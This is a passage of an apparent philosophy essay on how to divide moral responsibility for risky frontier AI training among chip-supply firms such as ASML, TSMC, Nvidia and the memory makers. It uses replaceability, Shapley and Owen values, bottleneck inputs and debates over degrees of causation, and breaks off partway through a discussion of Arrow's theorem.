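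The economists repeated the comparison with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer in place of each mouse. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups of eight. When everyone unexpectedly had to choose again, the figure for groups rose by 12.5 percentage points while the figure for individuals hardly changed, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. In another version, group members decided one after another and could see earlier decisions. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone after that took the money.

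These groups model redundancy better than replaceability, since nobody in them waits in reserve. Ziegler and colleagues studied a situation closer to the suppliers'. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16 per cent tried to trade even for almost no gain. The share rose to 32 per cent in a larger market, where each could trade three units but still had some influence on the total, and to 83 per cent when each trader could serve the whole market, so that the others could make up for anyone who abstained.

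Participants nevertheless considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so being replaceable made them more willing to do something they still regarded as wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a study by Bartling and Özdemir in which people did not use the excuse when a clear social norm condemned the selfish choice, so being replaceable may not always have this effect.

The experiments on mice and donations are weak evidence that replaceable people bear less responsibility. In the mouse experiment, refusing cost a participant €10 and saved the mice only if all seven others refused as well. For someone who put the chance of that at 25 per cent, refusing was worthwhile only if the lives of the eight mice were together worth more than €40 to that person. This calculation about what to do helps explain why the claim tempts people who care about consequences, but it doesn't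 show how responsible someone is for the dead mice after taking the money.

### A gunman with nine understudies

Suppose a gang leader wants a rival dead and has ten gunmen to choose from. He asks one, who shoots the rival. If that gunman had refused, the leader would have asked the other nine in turn, and each would have had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. The gunman's replaceability is 1 − 0.5⁹, or about 99.8 per cent. If his responsibility is proportional to one minus his replaceability, he bears about a five-hundredth of the responsibility he would have borne if nobody else had been willing. That can't be right, since he is a murderer either way.

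Earlier, killers who wanted to exploit redundancy had to recruit a third assassin who actually fired, but here the third only has to be willing to fire. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, saw the problem with using replaceability as an excuse. In an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, he said Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this no more excused him than it would excuse a murderer. Doctors who selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz also told an interviewer that the killing would have gone on without them.

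A supporter of the mild version can point out that Wu and Gerstenberg's participants never lowered anyone's rating by more than about a third. But it would be wrong to consider the gunman even a third less guilty because of his colleagues. A better reply is that the gunman intends the death, and that this intention matters so much that it hides any difference in causal responsibility. The suppliers don't intend a catastrophe, so they are more like a shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a customer he knows is planning a murder. Some people may find him a little less responsible if three other shops on the street would have sold the same rifle, though he is surely still seriously responsible.

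Irreplaceable wrongdoers may also seem worse because being irreplaceable can reveal something about their character. If nobody else in the gang would have agreed to shoot, the gunman did something that even other criminals would have refused to do. Wu and Gerstenberg make a similar observation about a firefighter who runs into a burning building, whose rare courage both makes her hard to replace and earns her credit. But ASML is hard to replace because its machines are extremely difficult to build, so its lack of competitors reveals nothing about its scruples or anyone else's.

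### Licensing a rival

A monopolist can deliberately reduce its share by making itself replaceable. Suppose all four suppliers are irreplaceable, so that each has a weight of 1 and a share of 25 per cent. ASML then licenses its technology to Nikon, which prepares to build EUV machines and would have a 90 per cent chance of delivering them in time if ASML stopped. ASML doesn't stop, and Nikon never sells a machine. ASML's weight still falls to 0.1, which brings the total to 3.1. ASML's share drops to about 3 per cent, while TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix each rise to about 32 per cent despite doing nothing new. Yet ASML has made frontier training harder to stop, which ought to count against it if the training is wrongful.

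People seem willing to pay for this sort of cover. Ziegler and colleagues mention a study by Falk and Szech in which almost a third of participants paid to make it less certain that a morally questionable outcome depended on them.

The defender's best answer is that granting the licence was also something ASML did. To measure how far the training depended on ASML, we should ask what would have happened if it had neither sold machines nor licensed the technology. Nikon would have had nothing to build, and ASML's replaceability would be zero again. This answer works well for anyone who arranges a substitute to escape responsibility. It also covers the gang member who talks a friend into standing by as a replacement.

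It doesn't help when the substitute appears without the supplier's involvement. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has finished a working EUV machine that it would have sold abroad if ASML had withdrawn, and nobody outside the laboratory ever finds out. On the view as stated, the machine makes ASML much less responsible for the training than everyone believes. This does not contradict Individualism, but it is hard to accept that a machine that printed no chips for anyone could determine how responsible ASML is.

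Shares could instead depend on how replaceable ASML had reason to think it was when it sold its machines. The secret laboratory would then not affect ASML's share. This is an improvement, but replaceability is difficult to estimate even for people with no motive to get it wrong. In the charity experiment, participants greatly overestimated the chance that the donation depended on them, and so did outside observers whom the economists paid for accuracy. A company's estimate of its own replaceability would deserve more suspicion than theirs, because the company profits from the sale it is trying to excuse.

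Dropping the requirement that shares add up to 1 would remove another oddity, since TSMC's responsibility would no longer rise when a substitute for ASML becomes available. In Wu and Gerstenberg's model, too, a carpenter's rating depends only on the other carpenters, not on the tailors. But if every supplier were certain to have a substitute, all four weights would be zero and nobody would be responsible for the training, as in the sceptical argument about redundant contributors. If we still required the shares to add up to 1, we would have to divide zero by zero to calculate them.

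### What a supplier should do and what it has done

Many of these difficulties disappear if replaceability matters mainly before the sale. When a company is deciding whether to sell, what it would achieve by refusing depends largely on how easily it could be replaced. After the sale, the question is what the company has done, and a willing competitor doesn't change that. Derek Parfit's case of a replaceable rescuer, who could leave a rescue to someone else and do more good elsewhere, is also about what someone ought to do.

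Lagnado and Gerstenberg draw a related distinction between pivotality, which is judged afterwards, and criticality, which is judged beforehand. They illustrate it with a 2012 council election in Walton, Kentucky. Shortly before the polls closed, Katie McDonald offered to go and vote for her husband Bobby, a candidate. He told her that one vote wouldn't matter, and he and his opponent then tied with 669 votes each. Her vote would have won him the election outright, but neither of them had much reason to expect that beforehand, and he did not blame her.

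The McDonalds' story also shows that the two questions are connected. We don't blame Katie McDonald partly because she had only a weak reason to rush to the polling station. If everyone had expected a tie, she would have had a much stronger reason, and staying at home would have been harder to excuse. Similarly, an irreplaceable supplier that can foresee a catastrophe has a stronger reason to refuse to sell than a replaceable one, because its refusal would probably prevent the risk, so it may deserve more blame if it sells anyway.

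Replaceability can affect blame, but we can explain how without giving ASML a larger share of responsibility for the training. Suppose companies have a duty not to take part in a wrongful project and a duty to prevent serious harm when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. A memory maker whom a competitor would certainly have replaced violates only the first duty, since it couldn't have prevented anything. ASML violates both if it could have stopped the training by refusing. The second violation makes ASML more blameworthy, but the memory maker's part in the training is still as wrongful as it would have been if no competitor could have replaced it.

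This account gives the right answer about the gunman, because the duty not to murder is just as strict when nine other people are willing to do it. It also fits the traders who thought trading equally inappropriate whether or not others would have replaced them. In Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment, 17.9 per cent of the participants who were sure the mice would die anyway still refused the money. They may have thought it wrong to be paid for killing the mice, even if they could not save them.

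## Stages with several suppliers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all supply memory for accelerators, so each is an active supplier, not just a potential substitute. A small invented market can show how much responsibility each active supplier would bear under different rules. It has one lithography firm, one foundry, two accelerator designers and three memory makers. All seven supply their inputs and frontier training goes ahead, though one firm at each stage would have been enough.

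This simplifies the real market and treats packaging as part of the foundry's work, but with only seven firms, anyone can check the arithmetic. The least realistic assumption is that any one memory maker would have been enough, and we can drop it once the yes-or-no case is clear.

### How far a firm is from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures a contributor's responsibility by how far it is from being decisive. Let *N* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that contributor. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), or 0 if it was not a cause. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch their votes before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree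 of responsibility is 1/6.

The lithography firm and the foundry are already decisive, so each scores 1. A designer would be decisive if the other designer had dropped out, which is one change, so each designer scores 1/2. A memory maker would be decisive only if both its competitors had dropped out, so each memory maker scores 1/3.

These scores add up to 4, so they are not portions of a fixed total. If every stage had a single supplier, all four firms would score 1, as they do on Zimmerman's view. The measure therefore gives necessary contributors full responsibility and reduces it only for redundant ones. Chockler and Halpern have some doubts about the scores even of necessary contributors. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although one of the hundred might feel less responsible.

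The reduction for redundancy is harder to defend as a claim about responsibility. Chockler and Halpern also use their score to describe how well a system tolerates faults. If each of three components scores 1/3, the system can lose any two of them and still work. Likewise, the memory makers' score means that training could have gone ahead without any two of them. That shows the supply is robust, but it is unclear why a robust supply should make a firm less responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

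In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions several alternatives. One halves the score for every change needed, so a memory maker would score 1/4 instead of 1/3, and nothing about the seven firms gives a reason to prefer either score.

Another alternative is to weight the contributors. In Chockler and Halpern's version, a contributor's score is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of whatever else would have to change to make it decisive. If the memory makers were weighted by sales, the biggest seller would score highest, which seems an improvement. But weights don't distinguish between necessary contributors. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They write that each person scores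 1/2 on the unweighted formula. This looks like a slip, because the porch would have held either load alone, so each person was decisive and scores 1 with or without weights.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) raises a different objection, that the formula ignores how many sets of changes would make a contributor decisive. This doesn't matter for the seven firms, because each redundant firm has only one smallest set of changes. But suppose training had needed memory from two of the three makers. Each maker would then have been decisive if either of the others had dropped out. It would score 1/2, the same as a designer, although it could become decisive in two ways and a designer in only one.

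We can calculate these scores only if we know how many firms supplied each input. For an agent who doesn't know, Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believes before it acts. Suppose a memory maker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both competitors will deliver and a 50 per cent chance that neither will. Its blame is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3, even if both competitors in fact deliver. This correction seems sensible, since a firm shouldn't escape blame just because its competitors happened to deliver.

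### Dividing a fixed total among seven firms

The Shapley value, a contributor's average added value over all the orders in which contributors can join, does divide a fixed total. The seven firms can join in 5,040 orders. In each order, the firm that completes the set of inputs needed for training gets the credit.

A memory maker completes the set only if it joins after the lithography firm, the foundry and at least one designer, but before both other memory makers. If both designers join before it, the four earlier firms can come in 24 orders and the two later ones in 2, which makes 48. If only one designer joins before it, there are 2 choices of designer, 6 orders for the earlier firms and 6 for the later ones, which makes 72. Each memory maker therefore completes the set in 120 of the 5,040 orders and gets 2.4 per cent. By the same method, each designer completes the set in 372 orders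 and gets 7.4 per cent, while the lithography firm and the foundry each complete it in 1,968 orders and get 39 per cent.

A simpler method builds on the NESS test, which counts a firm as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set. We count how many *minimal* sufficient sets each firm belongs to, where a set is minimal if removing any firm would make it insufficient. Each minimal set contains the lithography firm, the foundry, one of the two designers and one of the three memory makers, so there are 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 sets. The lithography firm and the foundry belong to all six, each designer to three and each memory maker to two. Dividing each firm's count by the total of 24 gives shares of 25 per cent each for the lithography firm and the foundry, 12.5 per cent for each designer and 8.3 per cent for each memory maker.

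*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) considers and rejects this method. Its counterexample is a committee vote, but a memory stage can have the same structure. For example, one large memory maker might be able to meet the whole demand alone, while any three of four small makers could meet it together. For any given choice of suppliers at the other stages, the large maker then belongs to one minimal set and each small maker to three. The method therefore gives the large maker a third as much responsibility as each small maker, even though it could meet the demand alone and no small maker could.

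Their own index counts every sufficient group in which a firm is decisive, even if the group also includes firms the group doesn't need. In the example just given, the large maker is decisive in 11 groups for every 3 in which a given small maker is, so the index ranks them in the right order. Among the original seven firms, the lithography firm is decisive in any group that also contains the foundry, at least one designer (3 possibilities) and at least one memory maker (7 possibilities), which makes 21 groups. The foundry is also decisive in 21, each designer in 7 and each memory maker in 3, for a total of 65.

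| | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley value | Count of minimal sets | Braham and van Hees's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography firm | 1 | 39.0% | 25% | 32.3% |
| Foundry | 1 | 39.0% | 25% | 32.3% |
| Each designer | 1/2 | 7.4% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Each memory maker | 1/3 | 2.4% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| *Both designers together* | 1 | 14.8% | 25% | 21.5% |
| *All three memory makers together* | 1 | 7.1% | 25% | 13.8% |
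| *All seven firms* | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four columns rank the firms in the same order, but the gaps between the firms' shares vary widely from column to column. The lithography firm's share is 16 times a memory maker's by the Shapley value and three times by the count of minimal sets.

### Seven per cent for an indispensable stage

Frontier training needs memory as much as it needs lithography. Yet under the Shapley value, the three memory makers together get only 7 per cent of the responsibility, while the lithography firm gets 39 per cent.

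This is because the Shapley value credits only the firm that fills the last gap. When seven firms join in random order, one of the three memory makers usually joins early, while other inputs are still missing. The last gap is much more often in lithography or fabrication, because only one firm can fill each of those. If there were more memory makers, memory would be the last gap even less often. With ten, the whole memory stage would get 0.6 per cent of the credit.

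Competition has no such effect on the count of minimal sets. Every minimal set has exactly one firm from each stage, so each stage gets a quarter. Braham and van Hees's index lies in between because it also includes groups with two or three memory makers, where the lithography firm is still decisive but no memory maker is.

The Shapley figure makes sense as a measure of bargaining power. Memory makers with spare capacity can't hold out for much of the profit, because a customer can turn to another supplier, whereas the only lithography firm can demand a large share. The figure makes less sense as a measure of responsibility. If the three memory makers merged and ran the same factories, memory's share would jump from 7 to 30 per cent and the lithography firm's would fall from 39 to 30. It is hard to believe that the merger would make the lithography firm less responsible.

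Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) make a similar complaint in *Shapley Revisited*, a paper on measuring how far each fact in a database is responsible for the answer to a query. They find yes-or-no Shapley values hard to interpret because seemingly unrelated facts can change how two facts compare. Similarly, the merger raises the lithography firm's share from 5.3 to 6 times a designer's, although neither firm makes memory. If we count minimal sets instead, the lithography firm's share is twice a designer's both before and after the merger.

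Bienvenu and colleagues propose a family of measures that add up the minimal sets to which a fact belongs, with weights that may depend on the size of the set. They don't claim that these are the only reasonable measures, but they prove that each one is the Shapley value of some other game. For the seven firms, the other game awards one point for each complete chain of suppliers that a group contains. The whole group contains six chains, and the Shapley value splits each point equally among the four firms in the chain, so each stage again gets a quarter of the total. Accepting the Shapley axioms therefore doesn't commit someone to 7 per cent for memory, because that figure also depends on dividing a single yes-or-no outcome instead of the six ways in which the firms could have produced it.

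Counting minimal sets has a weakness besides the one Braham and van Hees found. If training needed memory from two of the three makers, every minimal set would have five members, two of them memory makers. Memory would then get 40 per cent of the responsibility and lithography 20 per cent, merely because it took two firms to supply enough memory.

The *Owen value* avoids both problems. It applies the Shapley value in two steps, first between groups of contributors and then within each group (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *Dimensions of Power*). If the groups are the four stages, each stage gets a quarter, however many firms it contains or needs. For the original seven firms, this gives the same result as counting minimal sets. In the market with one large memory maker and four small ones, the large maker gets 15 per cent and each small one 2.5 per cent, which at least ranks them correctly.

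The Owen value seems the best of the rules considered here for dividing a fixed total. But the stages get equal shares only because someone has sorted the firms into four groups. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not comparable. If packaging became a fifth group, memory's share would fall from 25 to 20 per cent even if the supply of memory stayed the same. The Owen value therefore does not solve the problem of deciding how long the list of contributors should be.

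Braham and van Hees partly solve that problem by counting acts instead of firms. In one of their examples, three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed all the fish. Each firm has a third of the causal contribution. If one firm then takes over another's business and dumps both toxins, its share is two thirds, because each act still counts separately. Under this method, a merger of the memory makers would change nothing, as long as the merged company's supply still counted as three acts. Braham and van Hees assume that there is one appropriate way to count acts. There may be for toxins, but three memory factories under one management could count as three acts or as one.

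Their framework also handles timing poorly. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects that it can represent only direct causes, not causes that work through intermediate events. It therefore can't distinguish an assassin whose bullet kills the victim from one whose bullet arrives too late. Likewise, a memory maker whose stacks arrived too late to be used would still score 4.6 per cent on the index, unless someone first removed it from the list.

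### Eight million accelerators

So far each firm has either supplied an input or not, and any one supplier's output has been enough. In practice, factories have limited capacity. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year the foundry can make the logic dies for 12 million accelerators and package 10 million. The three memory makers can supply enough memory for 4.5 million, 2.2 million and 1.3 million accelerators, or 8 million in total.

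Every accelerator needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one determines how many the industry can build:

output = min(12, 10, 8) = 8 million

Memory is therefore the *binding input*. The other inputs have spare capacity, and the effect of a firm leaving depends on where that capacity is.

| Change | Logic (millions) | Packaging (millions) | Memory (millions) | Accelerators built (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
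| None | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Second memory maker leaves | 12 | 10 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Foundry cuts packaging by 10% | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| One designer leaves and the other takes over its orders | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Foundry leaves | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

When the second memory maker leaves, output falls by 2.2 million, or more than a quarter. Its two competitors are already selling everything they can make, so they can't replace any of it. Competitors without spare capacity can't act as substitutes until they have built new factories, so the second maker's replaceability that year is close to zero. If the largest maker had been able to supply another million, the loss would have been only 1.2 million.

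Memory makers also now bear more responsibility than designers. In the yes-or-no case, every rule gave a designer more responsibility than a memory maker, because a designer had only one competitor and a memory maker had two. Here a departing memory maker takes away capacity that nobody else has, while a designer can leave without any loss of output, provided that the other designer's chips can use the same factories and memory.

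A 10 per cent cut in packaging would not reduce accelerator output, because the foundry could still package more accelerators than the memory makers could supply. Output would fall only if the foundry cut packaging by more than 20 per cent. Packaging still contributes to output, since there would be no accelerators without it, so the effect of a small cut is a poor guide to the effect of a complete withdrawal.

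For the same reason, we shouldn't give the binding input all the credit for growth. If the memory makers add capacity for a million accelerators, output rises by a million, whereas adding the same amount of packaging capacity would have no effect. But the extra memory is useful only because the foundry had already built spare packaging capacity. If the foundry had built enough for only 8 million accelerators, the new memory would have gone unused.

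Repeating the Shapley calculation with quantities raises the memory makers' combined share from 7 per cent in the yes-or-no case to 30 per cent, the same as the lithography firm's. The output divides into three blocks of 4.5, 2.2 and 1.3 million accelerators, one for each memory maker. Each block needs the lithography firm, the foundry, its own memory maker and either of the designers, so each of the three indispensable firms gets 30 per cent of the block and each designer gets 5 per cent. The second memory maker's portion is 30 per cent of 2.2 million, or 660,000 accelerators, which is about 8 per cent of the total. The memory makers' share was smaller in the yes-or-no case because of the assumption that any one of them could have supplied everybody.

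Braham and van Hees handle quantities by dividing them into equal units and treating each unit as a separate act. In their example, one firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre, when one litre is enough to kill all the fish. That makes five half-litre acts, any two of which would have been enough. All five score the same, so the first firm bears 80 per cent of the responsibility and the second 20 per cent. If we divide the memory makers' supply in the same way, they bear 56, 27.5 and 16 per cent of whatever responsibility is assigned to the memory stage. This seems fairer than the equal thirds of the yes-or-no case.

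The size of the unit makes a large difference when there are several kinds of input, though Braham and van Hees point out that it makes none when there is only one. Suppose the outcome is that the industry builds all 8 million accelerators, and we split the memory into 80 units, each enough for 100,000 accelerators. Every unit is necessary. If lithography, fabrication and design count as one act each, memory gets 80/83 of the responsibility, or 96 per cent. With units half that size, it gets 98 per cent. We can use units to compare one memory maker with another, but we need some other rule to compare memory with lithography.

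### Packaging, then memory

Epoch AI's data from May 2026 show that the binding input for real accelerators changed within about a year. It tracks how much of three components goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon:

| Component | When it was scarce | Share of world supply taken by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging (TSMC's CoWoS) | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Nearly all at first, then roughly 80–85% as TSMC expanded |
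| High-bandwidth memory | From 2025, with shortages expected through 2027 | Over 90% in 2025, and nearly all in the second half |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | Less scarce in 2024 and 2025, but likely to become scarcer | About 11–12% |

In late 2024, therefore, a memory maker's withdrawal might have reduced accelerator output less than it would have a year later. Likewise, if we lower packaging capacity in the invented market from 10 million to 5 million, the second memory maker can leave without reducing output, because its competitors' 5.8 million is still more than the foundry can package.

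By 2025 memory was the bottleneck for accelerators. American demand grew as Nvidia and Google moved to chips with more memory, and Chinese demand collapsed at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed most of that market. In principle the controls freed memory for American designers, but they soon used nearly everything SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could produce. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three as effectively sold out. They were then much more like the memory makers with limited capacity than like the three interchangeable ones in the yes-or-no case.

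Logic wafers were different because phones, PCs and networking equipment use them too. If TSMC had made slightly fewer, accelerator designers could have outbid other customers, and phone makers would probably have gone short instead. Epoch AI expects accelerator designers to have less room to do this as Nvidia's next chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AI uses a larger share of the most advanced capacity.

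The shares in the table are indirect evidence of scarcity. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI chip designers would take most of it even if there were plenty. There is stronger evidence in the reports that the makers were sold out and that customers offered to pay for new production lines. The figures are also rough. Epoch AI put the four designers' share of packaging capacity in 2025 at over 90 per cent in one analysis, but reported 80–85 per cent for the period after TSMC expanded. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it from outside figures. It infers the number of chips mostly from companies' revenue.

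Spending on memory also suggests that its suppliers cannot easily replace each other. The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Spending on memory rose partly because each chip carries more of it. But if the suppliers could easily replace each other, as in the yes-or-no case, they probably could not charge such high prices.

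The changing bottleneck also affects what an extra lithography machine contributes. In 2025, a new machine making logic wafers at TSMC might have led mostly to more phone processors, at least in the short run. If SK Hynix had used the same machine to make more HBM, that would have eased the shortage that was limiting accelerator production. So ASML's contribution to the supply of accelerators can depend on which customer receives the machine, even though ASML is the only seller in both cases.

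A shortage of accelerators doesn't reduce frontier training proportionally. Companies also use accelerators to run finished models for customers, and a developer that cares most about its next model can move chips from that work to training. If the second memory maker's departure removed 2.2 million accelerators, the largest training runs might lose very few of them, while smaller AI companies and ordinary users went without. To know how much of the added risk depended on that memory maker, we would have to know who would have given up their chips.

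## Whether causal contribution can fix anyone's share

In the hypothetical market where memory is scarce, none of the 8 million accelerators would have been built without the lithography firm, and none would have been built without the foundry. Crediting each firm with all 8 million gives a total of 16 million, twice as many as the industry built. The Shapley value avoids this double counting, but its shares depend partly on the axioms of symmetry and efficiency, not only on what each firm did.

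Dividing responsibility equally and weighting it by replaceability both assume that firms cause an outcome to measurable degrees and that their responsibility is proportional to those degrees (Bernstein's Proportionality). Some philosophers deny that causation comes in degrees. Others think it does, but doubt that the degrees can determine how responsible anyone is.

### Forces and rectangles

In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, Sober (1994) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Suppose that gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared, that the electrical force alone would accelerate it by 2, and that both act in the same direction, so the total is 5. We can measure gravity's contribution as the acceleration it would produce alone, which is 3, or as the acceleration lost without it, which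 is 5 − 2 = 3. Both methods give the same result, and the two forces' contributions add up to the total, so Sober's question has a clear answer. Gravity accounts for three fifths of the acceleration.

Sober argues that we can't apportion an effect in this way when its causes interact. For example, a field 10 metres long and 4 metres wide covers 40 square metres. Each dimension's share is 0 if we measure the area it would cover alone, and 40 if we measure the area lost without it. Neither pair of shares adds up to 40. Another metre of length would add 4 square metres, but we can't infer from this how much of the existing area is due to length.

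If each of the four stages of AI hardware has a single irreplaceable supplier, any one supplier alone would have produced none of the added risk, and the absence of any one would have removed all of it. The four contributions add up to zero if we measure what each supplier would have produced alone, and to four times the added risk if we measure what its absence would have removed. Neither total equals the added risk, so a share of a quarter each is a stipulation.

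Suppliers within a stage can be more like the two forces. When memory is the binding input, the second memory maker alone would have supplied enough for 2.2 million accelerators, and without it the industry would have built 2.2 million fewer. The two figures also match for each of its two competitors, and the three makers' figures add up to the 8 million accelerators that the industry built. This is why counting units of memory worked for comparing memory makers but gave absurd results for comparing memory with lithography.

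Even within a stage, suppliers' individual contributions stop adding up to the total when another input is scarce. If the foundry could package only 5 million accelerators, the second memory maker alone would still have supplied enough memory for 2.2 million, but output would have been the same without it.

### The lightning and the oxygen

Perhaps we can rank causes even when we can't divide the effect among them. One measure is *degree of necessity*, or how close the effect came to depending on the cause. Another is *degree of sufficiency*, or how close the cause came to being enough for the effect. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, show that these can conflict, using the example of a forest fire started by lightning. The oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because there could have been no fire without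 oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without the lightning. But the lightning was closer to being sufficient, since it made a fire very likely, while forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn.

ASML's machines are like the oxygen. Frontier training would very probably have failed without them, but chipmakers could have used every one of them to make processors for phones and PCs. A finished data-centre cluster, with thousands of connected accelerators ready for an AI company to use, is more like the lightning. Once the company has the cluster, training is very likely, but the company might have rented another if this one had not existed. The table illustrates the contrast with invented figures.

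| | Chance that there would have been no training without it | Chance of training, given that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's EUV machines | 95% | 30% |
| One finished cluster | 20% | 95% |

The cluster's 95 per cent is partly due to the work of ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix, which the cluster already contains. Any supplier that delivers last will rank high on sufficiency for the same reason. If we hold fixed everything the other firms did, ASML's machines were sufficient too. Degrees of sufficiency therefore depend on what we treat as background, a difficulty they share with Kaiserman's account of joint causes.

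The philosopher Carolina Sartorio thinks such conflicts show that degrees of causation are an illusion. She criticizes an argument in the ethics of war. Theorists such as Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. As Sartorio points out in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, this argument assumes that people can contribute more or less.

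Demirtas (2022) describes the cases behind her argument in *Causation comes in degrees*. In one, you shoot at someone, but a bird collides with your bullet and slows it too much to kill by itself. The bird also dislodges a boulder, and the bullet and boulder together kill the victim. You seem to contribute less than you would have with an unobstructed shot, because your bullet was not enough to kill. In another case, you are one of many shooters whose bullets arrive together, and any one bullet would have killed. You again seem to contribute less than a lone shooter would, because your bullet was not needed.

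Your bullet was necessary only in the case with the bird, and sufficient only in the case with the other shooters. Sartorio says she no longer has any clear intuition about which case you contribute more in. Bernstein found the same conflict in her assassin cases and drew a weaker conclusion, that it is indeterminate which kind of contribution matters.

### In defence of degrees

Demirtas replies that philosophers don't usually give up a notion because two accounts of it conflict. Utilitarians and Kantians sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, and hardly anyone concludes that rightness is an illusion. This is a fair answer to the claim that causation has no degrees, but anyone who wants to use degrees of causation to rank ASML against the builder of a cluster still has to choose a measure.

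He also denies that causes must contribute equally whenever each is necessary and none is sufficient. Suppose a tank needs ten gallons of water, Suzy has seven, Timmy has three, and nobody else has any. The tank fills only if both pour in their water, yet Suzy seems to contribute more. The example works because gallons add up, but ASML and SK Hynix don't supply different amounts of the same thing.

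Another of Demirtas's examples counts against using degrees of causation to assign responsibility. Ten teenagers push a boulder off a trapped climber. Each is needed and each pushes as hard as possible, but one is stronger than the rest. Demirtas allows that one could say she deserves more praise because she did more of the saving. He also points out that one could deny this and keep degrees of causation by giving up Proportionality. The second response seems more natural to me, and anyone who accepts it can no longer infer a supplier's share of responsibility from its causal contribution.

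Some defenders of degrees settle the conflict by measuring causal contribution to responsibility by sufficiency. Suppose a training run needs memory for 100,000 accelerators, and Samsung supplies 90 per cent of it and Micron 10 per cent. If nobody else has memory to sell, the two are equally necessary, but Samsung comes much closer to supplying enough. Using sufficiency also removes the incentive to recruit accomplices, because a third assassin doesn't make the other two bullets less deadly. On this account, the ability to prevent the outcome is a separate ground for blame, which an agent either has or lacks. That would explain why the assassins in Hardy Victim can seem worse than those in Victim, even though each bullet in Hardy Victim was only half of what the death required.

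This is the best case for a single measure, and it fits the earlier suggestion that ASML may violate a duty to prevent harm as well as a duty not to take part in it. But the example with Samsung and Micron again compares amounts of one product. Between stages, sufficiency mostly assigns a larger share to whoever delivers last. Like Kaiserman's account, it also has trouble with the million grains of sand.

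### Leaving out the middle step

Baron and colleagues think that we can do without degrees of causation. They call the main argument for them the Practice Argument:

1. It is reasonable to hold some people more responsible than others for the same outcome.
2. This is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees.
3. Therefore, causation comes in degrees.

Baron and colleagues accept the first premise and deny the second. In an example they take from Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid at a lake. All of X's liquid ends up in the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but one drop of Z's evaporates. X seems more culpable than Z. One explanation is that X was more of a cause of the pollution, but we can equally well say that X caused more pollution. The second explanation requires only that pollution comes in degrees, which nobody disputes.

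The amount of harm doesn't always determine who seems more liable. In another of their examples, a company goes bankrupt after one director's mild negligence loses it a million dollars and another's egregious negligence loses it a hundred thousand. If the second director seems more liable, that is because negligence, like harm, comes in degrees, so again we don't need degrees of causation to explain the difference.

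They generalise this into a strategy of "cutting out the middleman". If someone claims that ASML is more responsible than Micron because it was more of a cause, and more of a cause because it was harder to replace, we can drop the middle step and say that ASML is more responsible because it was harder to replace. Nothing is lost, and it becomes easier to see that the claim needs a moral reason why being hard to replace should matter. The case of the gunman with nine willing colleagues suggests that it often doesn't matter.

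The philosophers also think that degrees of causation would be misleading, and they use their own paper as an example. One author might have had the idea without which there would have been no paper, another might have spent the most hours on the references, and a third might have written most of the words. The others might owe the most gratitude to the author who had the idea, but also think that she should do the revisions because she has done so little work. Each fact matters for some purpose, and calling one of them "the degree of causation" would wrongly suggest that it matters most for every purpose.

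Could we combine the measures into one overall ranking? Baron and colleagues argue that we can't, using a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. Majority rule shows the difficulty. Suppose three measures of causal contribution rank three suppliers as follows:

| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | ASML | TSMC | Nvidia |
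| Closeness in time | TSMC | Nvidia | ASML |
| Some third measure | Nvidia | ASML | TSMC |

ASML is above TSMC on two of the three measures, TSMC is above Nvidia on two, and Nvidia is above ASML on two, so the majority goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority rule. With three or more things to rank, no rule for combining rankings meets all of these conditions while always giving a complete and consistent result:

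- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every measure puts ASML above TSMC, so does the overall ranking.
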